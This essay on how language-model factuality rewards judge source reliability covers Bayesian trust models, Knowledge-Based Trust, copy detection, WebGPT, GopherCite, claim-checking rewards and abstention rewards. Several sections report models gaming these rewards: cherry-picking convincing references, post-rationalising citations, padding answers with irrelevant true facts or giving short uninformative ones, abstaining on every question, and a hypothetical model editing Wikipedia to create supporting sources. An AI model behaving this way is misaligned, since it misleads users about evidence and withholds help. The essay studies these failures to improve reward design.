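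The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model in 2003 of how a listener judges a source and its claim together. In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose the listener thinks the two equally likely, and that a randomiser asserts any given claim half the time. The source then asserts a claim that the listener thought 1% likely. A perfectly reliable source would do that only if the claim were true, so the listener's probability that the source is reliable falls from 50% to about 2%, while the probability of the claim rises from 1% to 3%. If the listener had instead thought the claim 90% likely, the probability that the source is reliable would have risen to 64%. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch report experimental support for the model as a description of how people revise their trust.

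Trusting a source less for contradicting a confident belief makes sense from the listener's point of view. Most people who say that the Earth is flat are unreliable about astronomy. But the penalty depends on what the listener believes, whether or not it is true. A biologist in 1950 who was 99% sure that humans have 48 chromosomes would have trusted a colleague less for reporting the correct number, 46.

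### When trust protects an error

Erik Olsson's model, from 2011, allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. The listener spreads her belief over every possible reliability x, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). If t is the average of those possibilities, and the source affirms a claim that she gives probability p, she updates twice:

new p = pt / (pt + (1 − p)(1 − t))

new weight on x = old weight × (xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)) / (pt + (1 − p)(1 − t))

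The first equation is Bayes' rule with h = t and f = 1 − t. The second equation shifts weight toward high reliabilities when the source affirms something she believes. If the source denies the claim, x and 1 − x swap places in these equations, and so do t and 1 − t.

Suppose a listener is 90% sure of something false, and a source that is always right keeps telling her it is false. She starts with moderate trust in the source, putting its reliability at two thirds on average, with more weight on higher values. The table compares her with a listener who never changes her trust, and with one who remembers every report and recalculates belief and reliability together from the beginning each time.

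| Denials so far | Trust fixed at two thirds | Olsson's equations, one report at a time | All reports considered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 69% | 79% | 75% |
| 3 | 53% | 81% | 69% |
| 4 | 36% | 86% | 64% |

After two denials, the listener who uses Olsson's equations puts the source's average reliability at 47%. She now thinks it is wrong more often than right, so the third "no" and each one after it make her more confident that the answer is yes.

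Her mistake is to use the same belief twice. She distrusts the source because it contradicts her, then treats that distrust as separate evidence when she judges the next report. The listener in the last column avoids this by considering two possibilities together: either the claim is true and the source is unreliable, or the claim is false and the source is reliable. Each denial favours the second possibility, and by the ninth she thinks the claim is probably false. However, her method is slow, and she has to keep every past report.

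Von Sydow and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which artificial agents each received ten reports from one source, and their beliefs were then compared with the truth. Agents that updated their trust in the source based on its reports were about as inaccurate as agents that kept their trust fixed, and slightly more inaccurate when the source was much better than chance. They also failed to recognise a source that was usually wrong, even though Olsson's model allows for such sources. Starting with accurate background knowledge helped somewhat. Merdes (2018) similarly finds in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* that updating trust this way fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough, so it helps least when people start with inaccurate beliefs.

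Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 communicating agents investigating a true claim, with evidence that was right 66% of the time. Agents that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the updating agents split into lasting camps, because each camp could treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view.

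Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow measured such splits in networks of up to 100 agents. They called a network polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure of the claim and at least one other was less than 0.1% sure. Isolated agents sometimes polarised if they updated their trust, but never if their trust was fixed. Communication made polarisation more common whether or not agents updated their trust, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. None of these agents had any motive except accuracy, so people can polarise without anyone reasoning in bad faith. However, the agents treat one another's reports as independent even when they come from the same evidence, which is realistic for many people but isn't ideal reasoning.

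A developer can make this mistake when choosing which documents a support reward should trust. The second method, picking sources because they agree with the textbooks, would have excluded the source that was right about chromosomes. The first method, picking sources because their past claims checked out, could have included it.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Checking past claims by hand is impossible for the whole web. In 2015, researchers at Google tried to estimate the reliability of web pages and the truth of their contents at the same time. Search engines had relied heavily on measures such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it, and so largely by its popularity. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, proposed scoring a page by how many of its facts are correct. Their method works as follows:

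1. Sixteen programs, called extractors, read web pages and record facts as triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).
2. The system gives each page a starting accuracy, 80% by default.
3. For each triple, it estimates the probability that the page really states it. Extractors that seldom invent facts count for more, and it also counts against a triple if a normally thorough extractor did not find it.
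4. For each question, such as Obama's nationality, it estimates the probability of every answer from the pages that give it, with more weight for more accurate pages.
5. It then resets each page's accuracy to the average probability of the facts on it, giving less weight to facts that the page may not really state. It also re-estimates the extractors' quality.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the estimates settle.

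Step 3 matters because extractors make far more mistakes than web pages do. In an example from Dong and colleagues, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extractors of mixed quality read these pages and together record "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each. Counting every extraction as a vote would produce a tie, and would penalise a page that correctly says "USA" if a bad extractor misread it. The system instead uses the agreement among the better extractors to classify many of the "Kenya" records as misreadings.

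That leaves four pages for "USA" and two for "Kenya". Suppose each page is right 60% of the time, and there are ten possible wrong answers, all equally likely. A page then gives the true answer with probability 0.6 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.04, a likelihood ratio of 15. "USA" has two more pages, so it is 15 × 15 = 225 times as probable as "Kenya", and the system gives it a probability of 99.5%. Four mediocre pages are enough for near certainty because independent mistakes should rarely agree, as with the lottery numbers.

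Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages. They scored the 119 million pages from which they believed they had correctly extracted at least five triples. To check the results, they randomly chose 100 websites scoring above 0.9 and examined ten triples from each. A site passed if at least nine of its ten triples were correct, the extractors had read at least nine correctly, and the facts were relevant to the site's topic and not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed, and the rest failed because of trivial facts, irrelevant facts or extraction errors. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip sites ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 ranked in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

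This is good evidence that popularity and accuracy are different, and that a high score usually means a site is accurate. It is weaker evidence about low scores, because the researchers did not check the accuracy of a similar sample of low-scoring sites. A site that is correct where most others are wrong would get a low score.

Using Freebase, a large database of facts, to set the system's starting accuracies also cut the squared error of its probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. But Freebase supplied more than half of the labels in the test, so part of that improvement may be circular. The test also counted a triple as false if Freebase had a different answer to the same question, so when Freebase was wrong, a page that was right would have counted as wrong.

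### When most sources share one mistake

The method assumes that pages make their mistakes independently. Dong and colleagues knew that some websites copy others, but left the detection of copying on that scale to later work. An earlier paper that Dong wrote with two other researchers shows why it matters. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, imagine five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copy the third, which is wrong about three people, and the fifth adds a mistake of its own. The copied errors win a majority vote on those three people, and the sources' apparent accuracy then turns upside down:

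| Source | Correct answers out of 5 | Answers that match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 (copies 3) | 2 | 5 |
| 5 (copies 3) | 1 | 4 |

A system that estimates the truth of claims and the accuracy of sources together would give sources 3 and 4 the most weight, which would make their false claims look even more probable in the next round. The same feedback loop affects Olsson's listener, except that here the initial false belief comes from counting copies.

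Shared mistakes help detect copying, because copiers repeat errors. Suppose two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, and each question has ten possible wrong answers. If the sources work independently, they will give the same wrong answer to only 0.4% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, that rises to about 16%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. Each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, since two good sources should often agree even without copying.

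The system has to know which answers are mistakes before it can count the mistakes that sources share. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava address this by estimating copying, accuracy and truth together, and by checking for copying from the first round, before copied answers can decide the vote. In the example, their method finds every correct employer by the fourth round. By the eleventh, it estimates the first source's accuracy at 97% and the third's at 40%, close to the true figures of 100% and 40%.

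In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected flight times and gates from 38 websites and checked them against the airlines' own sites for 100 flights. Several groups of sites shared data, and the four sites in one group were right only 53% of the time.

| Method on the flight data | Correct |
|---|---|
| Take the most common answer | 86.4% |
| TruthFinder (estimates source accuracy and truth together) | 79.3% |
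| 3-Estimates (does the same, and allows for hard questions) | 70.8% |
| Take the most common answer after removing known copiers | 92.7% |
| AccuCopy (also estimates who copies whom) | 94.3% |
| TruthFinder with source accuracies measured in advance | 95.7% |

Estimating each site's accuracy from its agreement with other sites did worse than a plain vote, because copied errors made bad sites look good. When Li and colleagues used measured accuracies instead, every method they tried beat the plain vote. That result is somewhat optimistic, since they appear to have measured the accuracies on the same flights they used for scoring, but it still supports checking sources against outcomes where possible.

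Detecting copies can also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues ran the same methods on stock-market data from 55 sites, where most of the copying was between accurate sources. AccuCopy scored 89.2% there, while a plain vote scored 90.8%. AccuCopy counted numbers very close to the truth as false, so it wrongly flagged sites that shared them as copiers.

Sources can also share a mistake without copying each other. They might use the same faulty instrument, or learn the same wrong number at university. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the search for copied mistakes covers only some of the ways sources can be related, and that other researchers have modelled more general correlations. But any method that works only from the sources' statements needs some disagreement among them to detect an error. If every textbook gives 48 chromosomes, they all look accurate and nothing marks the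 number as wrong.

Even a little disagreement among sources may not be enough to show that the majority is wrong. Li and colleagues examined 20 mistakes that AccuCopy made on the flight data. In seven of them, more than half of the websites gave the same wrong answer, and at most three others agreed with the airline. The researchers could tell the majority was wrong only because they had decided beforehand to believe the airline about its own flights.

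## Rewarding claims that reliable sources support

The researchers who tested truth-finding methods on flight data could tell when the majority was wrong because they had decided beforehand to trust the airlines. A developer who uses a support reward similarly has to decide which sources to trust for every kind of question users ask, and also needs a grader that can compare thousands of answers with the trusted documents.

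### WebGPT and its labellers

Modern support rewards go back to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), in which OpenAI gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages from a page. It saved the quotations as references and wrote its answer from them after it finished browsing. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

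The reward came from paid labellers, who compared two answers to the same question as follows:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read one of the answers along with the passages it cites.
3. Rate how trustworthy the sources behind that answer are.
4. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer is.
5. Do the same for the other answer.
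6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
7. Decide which answer is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Labellers did not have to research whether the claim was true. Their instructions told them to treat unsupported information as the most important factor in the overall decision, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

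Training used only the labellers' overall decisions. A reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons to predict which answer labellers would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The trustworthiness ratings could therefore affect WebGPT only by influencing a labeller's overall decision, and for most of the project labellers could skip them in nine comparisons out of ten. Even so, labellers preferred WebGPT's answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time.

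Nakano and colleagues give three reasons for grading whether sources support a claim instead of whether it is true. Grading support is easier, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, while almost anyone can compare a claim with a quoted passage. It is less noisy, because developers can write a clear procedure that different labellers will apply in the same way. It is also more transparent, because users can follow the references themselves.

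There is modest evidence that labellers' judgments are noisy. Pairs of labellers agreed 73% of the time, counting half a point when one had a preference and the other was neutral. That is not very high for comparisons that took about ten minutes each, since coin tosses would have produced a little over 50%. But labellers were judging which answer was better overall, so the figure doesn't show how much they would have disagreed if they had judged truth directly.

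Nakano and colleagues also warn that their method rewards cherry-picking. A model gets a higher reward for choosing references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in questions. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and quoted a web page in support.

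A more capable model might create the sources that support its claims. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever did it by chance. They considered this risk very low for WebGPT because it could only search and follow existing links.

### GopherCite and the Red Bull problem

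The following year, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a similar system called GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). They started from Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. GopherCite gives an answer and then quotes word for word from a page that Google has found. While the model writes the quotation, software allows only text that appears on the page, so the model cannot invent a quotation.

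Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. A plausible answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply in conversation. A supported answer came with a quotation that was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters were also supposed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, so the rating also checked truth, but only as far as each rater's knowledge went. Nobody rated the sources, and Menick and colleagues state that their system treats whatever pages the search returns as trustworthy.

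A reward model was trained on 33,242 pairs of rated answers. Its input included the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, so a quotation that meant something different in context could get a high score.

GopherCite did well by its own standard. Menick and colleagues tested it on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, after removing any that overlapped with the training data. Raters found 80% of its answers both supported and plausible, compared with 83.5% for the dataset's own answers and evidence. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. On 121 questions from ELI5, the figure was 67%. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions where its best answer had the lowest reward score, the figures for the remaining answers rose above 90% on Natural Questions and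 above 80% on ELI5.

GopherCite's results were very different on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues had the same answers rated in two ways. Raters who saw the quotations found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible. Raters who saw the answers without quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% of the answers were supported and plausible but false.

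When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Their comments suggest they knew the answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of these ratings.

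To say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, GopherCite needed a page to quote, and hardly anyone would bother to write that down. Clearer instructions would not have solved this problem. GopherCite did better on how much of the brain people use, because articles debunk the 10% myth. Menick and colleagues mention other true claims that no short quotation can support, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Requiring a quotation therefore makes some truths hard to state, especially negative ones, while a slogan or a novel may be enough to support a false answer.

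The training did not make Gopher more truthful on this test. Before the training, 31.0% of Gopher's answers were truthful and 21.2% were both truthful and informative. Afterwards, it almost always gave an informative answer, but more of its answers were false. WebGPT reached 75% truthful and 54% both truthful and informative on the same test, which Nakano and colleagues attribute to its training to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite had no such training, so the comparison gives their explanation some support, but the two systems also differed in their underlying models, search methods and raters.

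### Programs that check one claim at a time

WebGPT and GopherCite are now historical systems. Developers have replaced the underlying models, and programs now do much of the checking that labellers used to do. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer, which is far too expensive for a training run that produces many thousands of them. (This Chen is not the Chen whose support reward appeared earlier.) They use a program called VeriScore, which works as follows:

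1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims that someone could verify.
2. The program searches Google for evidence about each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims, F, by the total number of claims, T.

The result, F/T, is called factual precision. The original program took about two minutes per answer, and the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running many checks at once.

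A model can raise its precision without becoming more useful. In early experiments, someone asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law, so nearly every claim had support but hardly any answered the question.

To discourage this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a reward with three parts:

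R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term is roughly precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the weights λ and μ.

The weights matter a lot. An answer with 10 claims, all supported, gets 0.91 from the first term. An answer with 50 claims, of which 40 have support, gets only 0.78, although it contains four times as much supported information. If λ is 0.1, the detail term narrowly reverses the order, to 1.15 and 1.16. The results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, show the same tension:

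| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | How often a judge preferred the answer to the untrained model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

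The reward that led to the highest precision also produced the answers that the judge rated lowest. Adding the comparison lowered precision by only 1.6 points relative to rewarding precision alone, and made the answers better than the untrained model's more than half the time. So a support reward probably needs a separate measure of whether the answer addresses the question.

### One contradiction and no reward

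Chen and colleagues' support reward, described in the first section, scores the answer as a whole rather than counting claims. It is 1 if the answer contradicts none of the retrieved passages and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They define factual correctness as "the consistency between the generated content and reliable sources", so a correct answer is by definition one that reliable sources support. The reward is less strict than this definition because it depends only on whether the answer contradicts the sources.

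Under this rule, adding true but irrelevant facts to an answer earns no extra reward, but leaving claims out makes the reward more likely. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting a passage, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims earns it 21% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that a model learned to write short, uninformative answers when they set the penalty for drifting from its starting point too low.

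With a suitable penalty, the model mostly left out false claims. In a test of writing short biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8% in this test and from 47.6% to 29.2% in the other test of long answers. The reported 39.3% reduction is the average of the relative reductions in the two tests. The program that counted false claims is stricter than the reward because it checks whether retrieved documents support each claim, but it would still count a false claim as correct if the documents contained the same error.

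For each training question, Chen and colleagues searched Google for a reference response, apparently one that an OpenAI chatbot had once given to the same question, and saved up to ten of the resulting pages. They dropped questions with fewer than three pages. Their procedure has no step that rates a page's accuracy, so "reliable sources" in practice means pages that rank highly in a search for an earlier chatbot's answer. Any page that repeats that chatbot's mistake has a good chance of being included.

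A later test raises doubts about how widely the gains hold. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with the binary reward and scored their answers on both precision and the amount of supported information. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 68.1. But Qwen3-8B, the model behind the biography figures above, rose only from 65.6 to 65.8, and a smaller Qwen model got slightly worse. The two teams used different measures, so these results don't contradict the original ones. Still, removing false claims while keeping true ones should raise this score too, so the benefit may depend on details of the training.

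### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a grader more to check. Luo and colleagues use this reasoning in their method, calibration-aware generation. They run VeriScore on each step and label the step reliable if enough of its claims have support on the web. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's answer, removing or softening anything based on an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. They then train the model to imitate the results, so that it learns to label its own reasoning and write the more cautious answer without searching.

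This training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.5 to 71.8, both better than with the binary reward. It isn't strictly a reward, because the model copies corrected examples. But those examples depend on the same kind of evidence, so the model learns to predict which of its beliefs web sources will support.

Checking a model's reasoning can also improve a reward for correct answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that guesses correctly after several false statements still gets full marks, so training can reinforce the false statements too. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by adding a score for the reasoning to the score for the answer. The answer gets +1 if it matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't. The reasoning gets an average score between −1 and +1, depending on how well Wikipedia passages support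 its claims. The total also includes +1 for correct formatting or −1 for incorrect formatting.

The program that checks the claims makes mistakes of its own. It may approve a claim because the wording sounds right, whatever the evidence. So Xie and colleagues run every check twice, the second time without the sentence most relevant to the claim. If the program's verdict hardly changes, it probably wasn't using the evidence, and the claim gets less weight:

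w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2))

Here Δ is the change in the claim's score, which runs from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported). If a claim scores 0.8 and removing the key sentence lowers the score to −0.4, then Δ is 1.2 and the claim gets a weight of 0.99. If the score falls only to 0.76, the weight is 0.35. This measures whether the *checker* is reliable on that claim, but there is no similar test of Wikipedia itself.

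The method resembles Williamson's knowledge rule, which requires an assertion to be both true and well grounded, but it is more lenient because it adds the two scores instead of requiring both. A right answer with thoroughly contradicted reasoning gets about the same reward as a wrong answer with thoroughly supported reasoning. Xie and colleagues tested the reward on two small models with 3 billion weights each. Averaged over four tests of factual accuracy, one model scored 17.9 without training, 23.2 with rewards for answers and format alone, and 25.4 when checks on its reasoning were added. Most of the improvement came from the answer key. Two earlier methods that also reward supported reasoning did worse than the answer key alone on several of the tests, so adding a crude support reward to a good correctness reward can worsen results.

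These methods differ in what earns the reward, but also in how they decide which sources to trust:

| Method | What it favours | How it chooses sources |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Answers that labellers prefer after considering support | Bing's results, and labellers' ratings of trustworthiness |
| GopherCite | Answers that a quotation supports | Google's results |
| VeriScore as a reward | A high share of supported claims | Google's results |
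| Binary reward | Answers that no passage contradicts | Google's results |
| Calibration-aware generation | Content from reasoning steps with support | Search results |
| FARCA | Correct answers with supported reasoning | Wikipedia passages that come with the question |

WebGPT is the only one of these methods in which anyone rates the sources. The later methods reward support, but rely on a search engine or Wikipedia's editors for source reliability. Menick and colleagues partly defend this, arguing that a list of approved sources would not solve the problem because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every claim of interest. That is true, but trusting every search result has the same weakness, and there are ways to estimate a site's accuracy without a fixed list, such as checking its past claims.

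### How well the checkers check

Language models now do much of the grading, so a reward for supported claims can only be as good as their judgment about support. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a long report covering 25 topics, after altering about 60% of its claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cited a calculus textbook that correctly describes it as infinite. For each of 624 citations, the models had to decide whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. Leung and colleagues compared these decisions with labels that a panel of six models had produced and a human reviewer had checked and corrected.

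The checkers rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of those altered to state the opposite of the truth. Their main mistake was rejecting citations that did support the claim. Depending on the model, they rejected 18% to 47% of these. The most expensive checker cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in how well the models judged support were small enough to be due to chance.

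Training with such a checker could teach a model to hedge or to cite less, because even well-supported claims would often go unrewarded. The binary reward has less of this problem because it lowers the score only when the checker finds a contradiction, but it also lets unsupported claims through. Leung and colleagues used only one report, with far more errors than most, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But if most citations in ordinary answers are good, wrongly rejecting them would affect an even larger share of the training signal.

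Checking may also be needed more as models do longer research. Leung and colleagues cite earlier work, by several of the same researchers, in which citation accuracy fell by about 42% as research systems went from using their search tools 2 times to 150 times.

### Support, use and truth

A checker that approves a citation has established only that the document supports the claim. Readers may also assume that the model got the claim from the document, and that the document is right. These are three separate properties:

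| Property | What has to be the case | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The document backs the claim. | Comparing the two texts |
| Use | The document influenced what the model wrote. | Changing or removing the document and running the model again |
| Truth | What the document says is correct. | Evidence from outside the document |

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) examine whether models use the sources they cite. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page with that exact sentence. It may have read the answer there, or it may have already known the answer and then looked for a page that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which happened. In their experiments, up to 57%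 of citations were post-rationalised.

The design of some systems makes this more likely. If a system writes the answer first and then searches for sources, the sources cannot have influenced the answer. GopherCite reads its documents before it answers, but it writes the answer before it chooses the quotation. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the answer.

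Post-rationalisation weakens the argument for support rewards, even though a reader who wants to know the capital of Germany can check the page whatever the model's reasons were. Stella, the creationist teacher, is reliable because the textbooks determine what she tells her pupils. If a model makes up its mind first and then finds a textbook that agrees, its reliability depends on its own memory, and the quality of the textbook may make readers more confident than they should be.

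A support reward cannot test whether a claim is true. Suppose a model in 1950 had answered that humans have 48 chromosomes, quoting a textbook it had actually read. The textbook would have supported the answer, and the model would have used it, but the correct number is 46. Wallat and colleagues likewise note that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation because the cited document is itself false.

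### Cherry-picking and the proposed reply

Post-rationalisation easily leads to cherry-picking, because a model that has already settled on an answer will look for documents that agree with it. The likelihood ratio measures how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose 20 web pages independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time. If someone picks a page at random and it backs a claim, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a reader who started at 50% should move to 90%. If a model instead searches all 20 for a page that backs the claim, it will almost certainly find one when the claim is true, but it will also find one 88% of the time when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.14, and the reader should only move from 50% to 53%.

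The page and the quotation can be the same in both cases, so a grader who sees only the quotation cannot tell how the model found it and will tend to reward both equally. Checking support more carefully doesn't help, because the source does support the claim.

Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggest debate as a remedy. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Applied to citations, one model would quote evidence for a claim and the other would search for evidence against it. If the first model cited a single impressive study, its opponent could cite several failed attempts to replicate it. Debate could also help with claims that no quotation can prove, such as the claim that no US president was an AI researcher. The judge could accept that claim if an opponent with a strong incentive to find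 a counterexample failed to produce one.

WebGPT and GopherCite did not test this, so they provide no evidence that it works. The example of the 20 pages suggests that a very short debate would often fail. The wrong side also finds a page to quote 88% of the time, and a judge who sees one quotation from each side has learned nothing about who is right. In the other 12% of cases, the wrong side finds nothing to quote, which practically settles the question. When both sides have a quotation, the debaters need to show more, for instance that 18 pages agree with one side and only 2 with the other. Even that would mislead the judge if the 18 had copied one another, unless the opponent could show that they had.

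An opponent is also limited to evidence that somebody has recorded. In 1950, a debater arguing against the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes could have quoted Painter's 1923 remark that his best cells showed 46. But a judge who weighed that remark against some forty studies would probably still have chosen 48.

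## Rewarding answers that match the truth

A correctness reward checks answers against an answer key or an observed outcome, whereas a debate judge in 1950 could only weigh what people had already written about chromosomes. The developer still has to obtain the correct answers and decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with an abstention.

### The price of a wrong answer

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four of the best-known tests give no credit for abstaining: MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest ending to a passage), HumanEval (short programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A model trained on one of them would learn the guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

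Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use three rewards instead: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability q of matching the key, answering earns on average

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This is more than 0 only when q is above one half, so the model should answer when its answer is more likely than not to match, and otherwise abstain. If abstaining earns a points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + a)/2. A developer can also move the threshold by changing the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 90%, one wrong answer would cancel nine right ones.

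Group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer with the average of its group, reproduces the one-half threshold without requiring the model to state its confidence. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. The advantages are +1.51 for each right answer, −0.90 for each wrong answer and +0.30 for each abstention. If four answers were right and two were wrong, each abstention's advantage would be −0.30.

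Wei and colleagues trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. A language model marked the answers against reference answers. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B when it could read retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| +1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
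| TruthRL (+1, 0, −1) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL produces about 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the two-valued reward, and about 29 fewer wrong ones. The model in the middle row is preferable only to someone who values a correct answer nearly four times as much as avoiding an error. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The training therefore seems to have taught the model which guesses to withhold, but few new facts.

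Wei and colleagues also tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model got wrong in all 256 attempts. This did not improve on the simple reward. They suggest that the list of unanswerable questions goes out of date because the model's knowledge changes during training.

### Other rewards for abstaining

Wei and colleagues ran an experiment that can test the threshold formula's prediction. They trained the same model with three different rewards for abstention and measured its answers on CRAG.

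| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removed 6.1 correct answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. About 63% of the removed answers were correct, which fits a threshold that moved from 50% to 75%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 1.1 correct answers and 7.5 wrong ones. Only 13% of those were correct, so the model with the lowest reward was answering some questions it should have skipped even at a 25% threshold. The percentages are rough because they compare separately trained models.

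Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward works best. But they score models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which gives an abstention 0, just as the neutral reward does. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining scores higher, 51.6 points to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the reader, which is greater for a question about a prescription than for one in a pub quiz.

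The wrong reward can also train a model to abstain on every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. When abstaining earned −0.5, the smaller model, with 2 billion weights, answered everything and got 49.1% right. At −0.25 it abstained on 7% of questions, at 0 on 78%, and at +0.3 on all of them. A model that is right about half the time earns almost nothing on average by answering, so a small change in the reward for abstaining can switch it from answering to abstaining. Once it always says "I don't know", every answer in a group earns the same reward, so the training cannot teach it to answer again. The larger model, which knew more, still answered 59% of the questions at +0.3. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, but the jump in abstentions is far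 too large to be chance.

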